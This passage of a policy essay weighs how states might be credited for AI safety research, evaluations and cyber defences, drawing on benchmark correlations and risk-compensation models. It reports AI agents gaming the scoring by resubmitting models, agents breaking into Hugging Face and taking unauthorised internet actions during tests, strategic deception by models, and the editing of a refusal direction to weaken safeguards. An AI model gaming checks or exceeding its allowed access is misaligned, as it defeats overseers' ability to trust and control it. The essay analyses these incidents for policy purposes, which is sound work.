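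Developers can also adopt the part of a tool that makes their models more capable without the part that makes them safer. If A does this while B and C use the whole tool, A's risk rises to 4.8 per cent and the total to 7.5 per cent, so C has made the world more dangerous by publishing the tool. Developers can use human feedback in this way, by training on ratings of helpfulness and ignoring ratings of harm.

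### Reporting both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure how their work affects capability. They recommend reporting both how much a method improves a safety score and how it changes scores that track general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or rewards earned in video games. The aim is to show "a reduction in total risk", not just a better safety score. They suggest that more cautious researchers look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged.

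Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those in a system's training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so someone who only trains a more accurate classifier has not made it safer than it would have become by default. But some methods improve detection without adding much accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count these as progress on safety.

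Some safety researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build them. They are also unconvinced by organisations that want to win the race because they believe their own motives are the purest. They think it "highly dubious" that such an organisation could keep its lead, and say that even if it could, it might lower risk more by spending the money on safety. A government that argued its companies must stay at the frontier because they do the best safety research could face the same reply.

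The demand is reasonable, but these measurements can't fully meet it. Suppose a method raises a model's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its safeguards) by 20 points and its mathematics score by 2. The balance between safety and capability has probably improved, but total risk may not have fallen, because neither score is a probability of catastrophe. The direction is clearest when the safety score rises and the capability scores don't move.

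Benchmark scores also leave out indirect contributions. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "simplistic" to require all work to reduce risk directly, because safety culture, well-resourced safety teams and better monitoring can prevent accidents without correcting any single fault. A state that paid to train safety engineers might do a lot of good but have no benchmark result to report.

### Which safety scores tracked capability

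In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from capability. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

They then put the scores on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which models differ most. This gives each model one capability score:

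capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights. The single score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues ranked these models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other. They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

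| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment of different groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks generated by an algorithm (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
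| Resisting sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. MT-Bench was one of them, which supports the suspicion that training a model to please people largely means training it to be competent.

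A high correlation between a safety score and general capability suggests that the score will improve as models become more capable, with or without safety research. A state that claims credit for a better TruthfulQA score may therefore be claiming a risk reduction that would have happened anyway. Safety research has more to add where the correlation is strongly negative, because those problems get worse as models become more capable. For example, the more capable chat models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

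However, correlations between models don't show what a particular method does. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across chat models. It can still be a fair way to compare methods on a single model. To judge a contribution, researchers need to test the same model with and without it.

These results come from older models, such as Llama-3 70B, and the correlations may differ for today's models. Later findings give some support to the contrast between knowledge and behaviour. Scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 found that frontier models make fewer accidental false statements than before, but that some have deceived people strategically. They also found that AI systems have outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse.

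Chen and colleagues test each model before and after training, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. They also check general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. A method fails if it makes the model clearly worse at any of these, but passes if it makes the model better. The check keeps the model useful, but it is not designed to catch the capability gains that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika.

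### Safety research that also builds capability

The participants in Singapore, more than a hundred people from 13 countries, divide technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse. They made resilience a separate area only in 2026, after a growing number of incidents exposed the limits of prevention. Their priorities range from keeping weapons-related text out of training data to screening orders for synthetic DNA.

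They want this research to make AI more trustworthy, not merely more powerful. They also expect research on reliable AI agents to help innovation, because companies hesitate to use agents they can't trust. Work that is generally agreed to be safety research can therefore still speed up the spread of AI.

Blomquist and colleagues try to separate safety work that leaves capability alone from work that tends to advance it.

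| Separable from capability work | Entangled with capability work |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Technical alignment research that needs an advanced understanding of AI |
| Protocols for testing safety | Evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident-response plans and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that raise performance |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour | Scalable oversight |
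| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. The evidence supports classing it as entangled with capabilities. Researchers often test oversight methods on difficult question sets, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on two of these, GPQA and QuALITY, correlated with capability at 77.7 and 88.8 per cent. On such tests, a method that helps people get reliable answers out of a model is hard to distinguish from one that makes the model better at answering. A technique for catching a model that hides flaws in its code would be valuable even if the model became no better at coding, but these question sets don't measure how well such a technique works.

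Tools for explaining AI behaviour are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues list them as separable, although they also warn about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. An auditing tool that only displays what a model is doing may well be harmless. But interpretability researchers have found that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity. Chen and colleagues' agents edited this direction as part of their defence against jailbreaks, but anyone who has downloaded a model can use the same finding to weaken its refusals. This can be dangerous even if the model becomes no more capable, so a capability benchmark could miss the problem.

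A research field's name is a poor guide to whether a contribution lowers risk, so governments would have to look at what each finding lets people do.

### When AI systems do the research

AI agents may soon produce much of this research. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model. The agents could read one another's results before trying again, and continued until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

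The score for each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

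Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They tackled seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

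The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the processors. A single human researcher, at $150 an hour, cost up to $1,200 for the day.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet's repairs closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Anthropic was studying its own models, and nobody has tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

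If the results hold up, a fix for a well-understood failure will soon be worth little as a national contribution. Anthropic has released the agents' software, so other developers could use their own agents to find a similar fix. A state that publishes one may therefore save them only a few days and a few thousand dollars compared with the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the contribution. A scheme that credited states for each published method would be especially easy to exploit, since the agents in this one project proposed 1,601 methods.

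Work that the agents can't do would become more valuable. The agents need a benchmark to work against, and none exists for failures that nobody has noticed or that happen too rarely to measure. Finding such failures and building tests for them could be worth more than another method for reducing sycophancy.

People also have to check what the agents produce. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of the attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They warn that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A state that verified automated research for everyone could therefore make a real contribution without discovering anything new.

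Automation also gives states with frontier developers a new argument for leniency. The agents run on frontier models, so these states can claim that their AI industries make safety research cheap. The argument has some merit, but the same models can also speed up work on capability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether alignment could keep up with models that help to build their successors. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Much of their software could probably search for capability gains too if given different benchmarks.

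### Telling whether a contribution lowers risk

A contribution clearly lowers risk if it makes a catastrophe less likely without giving anybody a better product or a new way to do harm. Shared filters that keep instructions for biological weapons out of training data nearly meet this standard, because almost no developer gains from training on such instructions. The scientists in Singapore consider careful filtering the safeguard that is hardest to remove from a model once people can download it. Shutdown mechanisms and incident-response plans qualify if developers use them and don't take more risks as a result. The benefit of any of these measures may still be small.

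Some findings make systems safer but also more capable, more marketable or easier to misuse. Human feedback, reliability research and much of scalable oversight have this mixed effect, as do interpretability findings that let people alter a model. A state should get credit for such work only if the same model is tested with and without the method for both capability gains and losses, and the likely reduction in risk outweighs the side effects.

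If nobody has made those comparisons, or no benchmark measures the failure, the direction of the effect is unknown. This is still true of many of the methods the automated researchers found, because a method that made a model more capable would have passed their check. Such work deserves further testing and may deserve a grant, but it should not entitle a state to train larger models.

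## Shared evaluations and defensive technologies

Evaluations provide information about how dangerous a model is, and defensive technologies protect the people it could harm. Unlike public safety research and alignment tools, which lower risk by changing how developers build AI systems, neither changes the systems themselves. Both help only when others act, because a developer or government has to respond to the evaluation and the people at risk have to install the defence.

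### What a test result is worth

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what harm a model could do, such as breaking into computers or helping to build a weapon. Alignment evaluations measure how inclined the model is to do harm. A worrying result could lead a developer to pause a training run, train a smaller model, delay a release or tighten its security. Reporting the result can also help other developers avoid the training method behind it.

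If the result changes no decision, the test hasn't lowered risk. Its value is therefore

chance that it changes a decision × harm avoided if it does

In the example of states A, B and C, A's development has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Suppose A releases one model a year, one in five of its models is dangerous, and each dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. C publishes a test that detects three-quarters of dangerous models. A acts on half of the warnings by adding safeguards, which cut a dangerous model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20 to 4 per cent.

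- Chance of a changed decision: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 7.5%
- Value of the test: 7.5% × 16 percentage points = 1.2 percentage points

A's risk falls to 2.8 per cent. If risk is additive, C's test removes more risk than the 1 point C's own development adds.

The test's value falls quickly under less favourable assumptions. If A ignores every warning, the test is worth nothing. If A already has an equally good test, C's test adds value only by detecting dangerous models that A's misses. If it detects a third of those, it is worth about 0.13 points.

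A test can even do harm. Shevlane and colleagues worry that people will trust evaluations too much and release risky models "under a false sense of security". In the example, 5 per cent of A's models are dangerous but pass C's test. If A drops other precautions after a pass, and this raises each of these models' chance of causing a catastrophe from 20 to 44 per cent, the added risk cancels the test's entire benefit.

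### What governments share

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. Researchers can use Inspect to give a model a multi-step task, score the result and record what the model did. Over 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

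Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which it said had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Other governments also use Inspect, and METR, another independent tester, has built its evaluation platform on it. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods that serious testing requires, such as safe places to run untrusted code.

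Government institutes also test models together. Their international network dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In its first exercise, in November 2024, the network ran tests on two software platforms, one of them Inspect, and examined how differences in method affected the results, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

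The third exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, was the largest. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States among the participants. The participants tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The safer of the two models passed at most about 57 per cent of the tests in any language, and the other at most about 35 per cent. Pass rates in an earlier exercise on conversations had reached about 99 per cent, although the models and topics were different. The institutes also tried using AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. Their grades differed from those of human graders in about 23 to 28 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient.

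The United Kingdom led the work on hacking ability. Testers found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

AISI says the main aim was to improve testing methods, and the published results call the models "Model A", "Model B" and so on. Anonymity is sensible for work on methods, but it prevents outsiders from using the results to question a particular release. The exercise lowers risk only if it makes later tests more accurate. In the worked case, raising C's detection rate from 75 to 80 per cent would add 0.08 points to the test's value.

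The network had completed its first guidance on best practice by the time it met again in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises advice from France's evaluation institute that testers with limited resources should first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. A government claiming credit for an evaluation could reasonably be required to answer the same questions.

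Governments also publish evaluations of named models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts, and it completed the attack in one of ten.

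TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway. The release may have been reasonable, given how far the model was behind the leaders. A test can also be worth running even if it changes nothing, because nobody knows the result beforehand. But the British and American governments did not control the release, so they probably had little chance of influencing it. The evaluation may have been more useful to companies with weak defences, which learned that an attacker would soon be able to download a model capable of breaking into a network like theirs.

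### Why some tests should stay private

Spreading evaluations has dangers of its own. Shevlane and colleagues fear that it could spread dangerous know-how in four ways:

- Results can reveal that a new kind of attack is possible, which may encourage others to pursue it.
- The questions and tasks in a test for dangerous abilities can serve as training material for those abilities.
- Techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities also work for people who want to misuse a similar model.
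- Researchers sometimes train a dangerous model in order to study it, and that model could get out.

The Canadian institute in the network recommends what it calls "selective disclosure", according to AISI. Evaluators would state the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive material on biological weapons, hacking and ways around safeguards.

Publishing a test also makes it easier for a model to pass without being safer. Developers may train on the questions by accident, because online copies end up in the training data, or on purpose, to get through an audit. Shevlane and colleagues compare the deliberate case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In the worked case, if training on C's test halves its detection rate, the test's value falls from 1.2 to 0.6 points, and more of the dangerous models pass.

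Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private. But they warn that even with private tests, developers who keep only the training methods whose models pass may over time select methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

A competitor can also learn from evaluation results that it is falling behind, and might then take less care over safety. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report alignment problems to one another promptly, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold.

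A scheme that gave credit for each published test would reward states for releasing material they should keep private. It would be better to credit a state for running private tests on other countries' models and giving the developers the results. This would warn the developers of any risks the tests found without revealing the test questions.

### Tests that reached real systems

Shevlane and colleagues also foresaw that a test might do damage while it was running, and several did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, according to an investigation METR published in August. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported.

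AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a further case, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs in July. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' capabilities. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

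The expected harm from running a test has to be subtracted from its value. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, which need a capable model and fairly realistic conditions. AISI has since begun tightening its controls on internet access and introducing live monitoring. Its report could have considerable decision value if other testers make similar changes, but a state shouldn't earn extra credit for discovering a danger that its own carelessness helped create.

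### Protecting the people at risk

Defensive technologies protect the potential targets of an attack. Software repair removes the flaws that attackers use to get into computers. Biological surveillance, such as checking sewage or patients' samples for unfamiliar pathogens, gives health authorities earlier warning of an outbreak. Protective equipment, such as good respirators for hospital staff, limits how far a disease spreads.

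None of these defences depends on who built the AI model behind an attack. In the earlier example of misuse, C's safety tool achieved nothing if A declined it, but a defence that stops a quarter of attacks lowers the risk from 4 to 3 per cent whether or not A cooperates. It also works against attackers who use untested models or no AI at all. Surveillance and respirators would help in a natural pandemic too.

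A defence protects only where people have installed it. If half of the possible targets have the defence and attackers choose at random, it stops an eighth of attacks and the risk is 3.5 per cent. If attackers can tell which targets lack it, the risk may not fall at all. Disease surveillance is a partial exception because an early warning in one country is useful everywhere, though the warning comes later if the outbreak starts somewhere without surveillance.

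The clearest measurements come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that teams built systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and provided 11 repairs for them. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws.

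DARPA required the seven teams in the final to release their systems as open source, then paid them to use the systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, for $830,000 in prizes, or $10,000 a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

These figures count flaws, but a credit would have to measure attacks prevented. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), researchers and companies have catalogued roughly 95,000 software flaws this year, and the US government lists only about 200 of them as known to have been used in attacks. If the 83 flaws were a random sample, the chance that at least one was on that list would be about one in six. The 83 probably matter more than most flaws, because DARPA's teams chose widely used software. The government's list also omits attacks that nobody noticed, but a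 large number of repairs may still prevent few attacks.

Uptake is slow as well. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Theori, which came third in the contest, has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators think their own staff are good enough, and others can't get permission. Operators may still benefit indirectly, because their suppliers often build products from the open-source software that the teams have repaired.

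Even a good fix takes time to reach users. Another edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious Linux flaw that Anthropic had reported. Linux's developers fixed it in mid-October, but at the end of the month the makers of two widely used versions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their products as vulnerable.

### When a defence also helps attackers

A respirator is of little use to someone planning an attack, but a program that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, because both begin by finding a flaw. In an October 2026 test, an OpenAI system produced 948 working attacks on a standard version of Linux for about $1.2 million, according to Hackaday. OpenAI is helping to repair the flaws, but someone else with a comparable system would not have to.

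Suppose a popular program has 100 hidden flaws, and attackers working by hand would find 5 of them. A state publishes a tool that finds all 100. Defenders repair 90 before attackers can use them, and the attackers, who have the same tool, find the other 10. The program now has far fewer flaws, but attackers can use 10 instead of 5. The tool leaves attackers with fewer flaws to use only if defenders repair more than 95.

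Whether a cyber tool lowers risk depends mainly on how quickly people can fix the flaws it finds. Tools that write and check fixes are safer to share than tools that only find flaws. This counts in favour of DARPA's contest, which gave priority to fixes in its scoring. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the systems' ability to validate their fixes may be especially useful to infrastructure operators, who often struggle to test fixes on their unusual equipment.

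### Early access or open release

Whereas DARPA chose openness, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

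The head start is short. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent models that anyone can download matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figure applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would appear between August and November 2026.

Repairs have not kept up with that schedule. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In his June post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that outsiders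 had to take Anthropic's claims on trust. He called the withholding of details "a big problem". Anthropic argues that publishing details before users have updated their software would put them at risk, and that some repairs happen without announcement.

Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Companies can repair their own code much faster. Users of a separate Anthropic security product, which runs on a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

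Early access therefore works best for organisations that can repair the software themselves. For open-source projects, funding maintainers might reduce risk more than providing another way to find flaws. Restricted access also leaves out most defenders, including those in countries that the developer or its government doesn't trust. Those left out benefit only when a partner repairs software they also use.

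Defenders can use open tools without a company's invitation. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Releasing tools openly also does less harm once attackers have equally good ones.

A sensible policy would be to restrict a new tool while it finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, and to publish it when attackers are about to catch up anyway. In either case, states should earn credit for repairs that people have installed, because credit for each flaw found would give them a reason to flood maintainers with reports.

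### When the defender helped create the danger

The state that offers the best cyber defences may also host the companies whose models make attacks easier. Its defences still lower risk, but they remove some risk that the state itself added.

Suppose a defence cuts the risk from every state's models by a fifth. Under the additive rule, total risk falls by 1.4 percentage points, from 7 to 5.6 per cent. If C supplies the defence, 0.2 points of the reduction come from C's own models and 1.2 points are spillover, meaning a reduction in risk from other states' models. If A supplies the same defence, 0.8 points come from A's own models and 0.6 points are spillover, half as much as when C supplies it.

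The distinction matters most when a credit is a grant or counts towards a duty to contribute. If C's own risk doubles to 2 per cent, the same defence removes 1.6 points instead of 1.4, so C would get a bigger reward for becoming more dangerous. Counting only the spillover, which stays at 1.2 points, avoids this. In an offset based on net risk, C gains nothing from the change, because its added risk rises by much more than its credit. The reduction in C's own risk can therefore count in such an offset, as long as the agreement counts it only once.

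However, the frontier state may also have caused some of the risk in other states. Its companies may have shown that an ability was possible, or attackers elsewhere may be using its models. If half of C's 1.2 points of spillover come from reducing dangers that would not exist without C's research, C deserves credit for only 0.6 points.

A frontier state can reply that others would soon have developed the same abilities, so its companies brought the danger forward by only a few months, while its repairs will last for years. AISI estimates that followers are four to seven months behind, but this doesn't measure how fast they would have moved with nobody to follow. Shevlane and colleagues recall a remark about the atomic bomb in the 1940s that its most valuable secret was the fact that it was possible. If the same is true of AI-assisted hacking, the leading state's claim is much weaker than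 the short lag suggests.

Biological surveillance and protective equipment raise this difficulty less often, because natural diseases create a need for them whatever AI companies do. For the same reason, a government may have planned to pay for them anyway.

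## How developers and rival states respond to safer technology

The example of states A, B and C assumed that developers who adopt C's tool otherwise carry on as before. But they might build more capable systems or release them sooner, because the tool makes this less dangerous. This is risk compensation, an idea that became well known in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

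### Spending safety on capability

Suppose A's AI systems have a capability of 100 on some scale, and each unit of capability adds 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, making 4 per cent in all. A new tool halves the risk per unit. If A stays at 100, its risk falls to 2 per cent. If A responds by doubling its capability to 200, its risk returns to 4 per cent. At 250 it is 5 per cent, higher than before the tool existed.

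In general, if a tool cuts the risk per unit by a fraction *f*, the growth in capability that cancels the benefit is

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)

Capability growth of a third is enough to cancel the benefit of C's original tool. That is the same limit as for a capability side effect, but here developers choose to add the capability. The formula assumes that risk rises in proportion to capability. If risk rises with the square of capability, growth of 41 per cent cancels a tool that halves the risk, and doubling capability takes A's risk to 8 per cent.

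Growth counts as compensation only if the tool caused it. If A was going to double its capability anyway, the tool has halved the risk A would have run without it.

A developer doesn't have to be reckless or misinformed to respond in this way. Imagine one that values its present position at 20. A new system of capability *c* would be worth a further *c*, but a disaster would leave the developer with nothing. The chance of a disaster is *c*/*S*, where *S* stands for the state of safety knowledge. The developer's expected payoff is then

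(20 + *c*) × (1 − *c*/*S*)

which is highest when *c* = (*S* − 20)/2. Suppose also that nobody can build a system with a capability above 100.

| Safety knowledge (*S*) | Capability chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The percentages are unrealistically high to keep the sums simple. When safety knowledge doubles from 100 to 200, the developer builds a system so much stronger that the risk rises slightly. Its present position gave it a reason to be cautious, but that reason weakens as the possible gains grow. Once the developer reaches the limit of what it can build, further safety knowledge lowers the risk. Aviation probably went through both stages. Few people died in the earliest aircraft because few were willing to fly, and crashes became more common once aircraft were safe enough to carry the public.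 Later improvements made flying much safer.

A developer would suffer only part of the harm from an AI disaster, because much of it would fall on other people. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a resulting "dangerous valley", a range of safety levels in which releasing a system benefits the developer but not society. A developer keeps a system less safe than this in the laboratory, because releasing it would hurt the developer too. A system safer than this does little harm after release. Safety research therefore makes things worse if it moves a very unsafe system into the valley and no further.

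Suppose that releasing a system is worth $10 billion to its developer and $30 billion to the world, while a disaster would cost the developer $50 billion and the world $1 trillion. The developer can expect to gain from release if the chance of a disaster is below 20 per cent, but the world can expect to gain only if it is below 3 per cent. If a tool cuts the chance from 25 to 12.5 per cent, the developer will release the system, creating an expected loss to the world of $95 billion. If a tool cut the chance to 2 per cent, the world would have an expected gain of $10 billion.

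Guest and colleagues propose licensing releases so that a regulator can block any that pose more risk than society will accept. They also propose restricting access to very large computing clusters and protecting model weights from theft, so that fewer developers could push everyone into the valley. With these precautions, they expect public support for alignment research to be highly beneficial. A state that licenses releases would therefore have a better claim to credit for its safety tools than one that leaves release decisions to its companies.

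### What competition adds

A developer with rivals has a further reason to take risks, because caution may let those rivals take the lead. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app. In the model, companies competing to build a new technology choose how much risk to accept. A curve gives the highest performance they can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids a disaster. Jensen and colleagues apply the same tradeoff to the price of computing power.

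After a safety breakthrough, companies that keep their systems' performance the same become safer, but they can instead build riskier systems to beat one another. Modeling Cooperation shows that this can erase the whole safety benefit, even if the breakthrough is cheap to use and every company knows about it.

Compensation stops at the performance boundary, the point where more performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary can't use a safety breakthrough to get further ahead, so the breakthrough makes it safer. Small safety improvements therefore do the most good among companies that care least about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. More careful companies may respond to a small improvement by becoming less careful, so only a large one is sure to help.

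A breakthrough can also raise total risk in the model, but only if the improvement extends to every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In this model, safety work seldom backfires, and the more common danger is that it achieves less than its makers hoped.

A treaty limit on training could work like a performance boundary. If an agreement keeps A at 100 units of capability, the tool that halves its risk cuts that risk to 2 per cent, and A can't expand in response. But if A receives an offset that lets it go to 200 units, its risk returns to 4 per cent, because the offset removes the rule that protected the tool's benefit. Even without an offset, the protection is imperfect, since a limit on computing power doesn't stop developers from finding better algorithms or giving their systems more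 dangerous work.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that safety work can backfire in more cases. In their model, two states race for a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise over time. In every period, a state can wait or use any version of the technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster, while a version one level lower is safer. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's by *e*, a number below 1 that measures the enmity between the two.

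In one case that Stafford and colleagues calculate, *e* is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each use of the safer version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The states' behaviour depends on the corresponding chance for the most powerful version:

- Above about 20 per cent, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both use the safer version.
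- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use their most powerful version.
- Below about 17 per cent, both always use their most powerful version.

A discovery that cuts the chance from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race, because the states stop waiting and use everything they have. Once the chance is below 17 per cent, further cuts lower the risk, because the states are already using everything. These results assume that the states settle on the safest stable combination of strategies, so real states might do worse.

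More enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research less likely to backfire. Bitter rivals are already willing to use their most powerful technology, so making it safer reduces their caution less. Sharing a safety tool with an enemy might therefore be better than sharing it with a moderate competitor.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or starting a war by mistake, and a modest safety advance could persuade governments that the weapons are ready. In this preliminary work, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their findings until they can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version safer, to encourage states to use it instead. Crediting states for each small advance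 would encourage them to publish too early. But a state that withholds a partial solution leaves anyone already using the technology without it.

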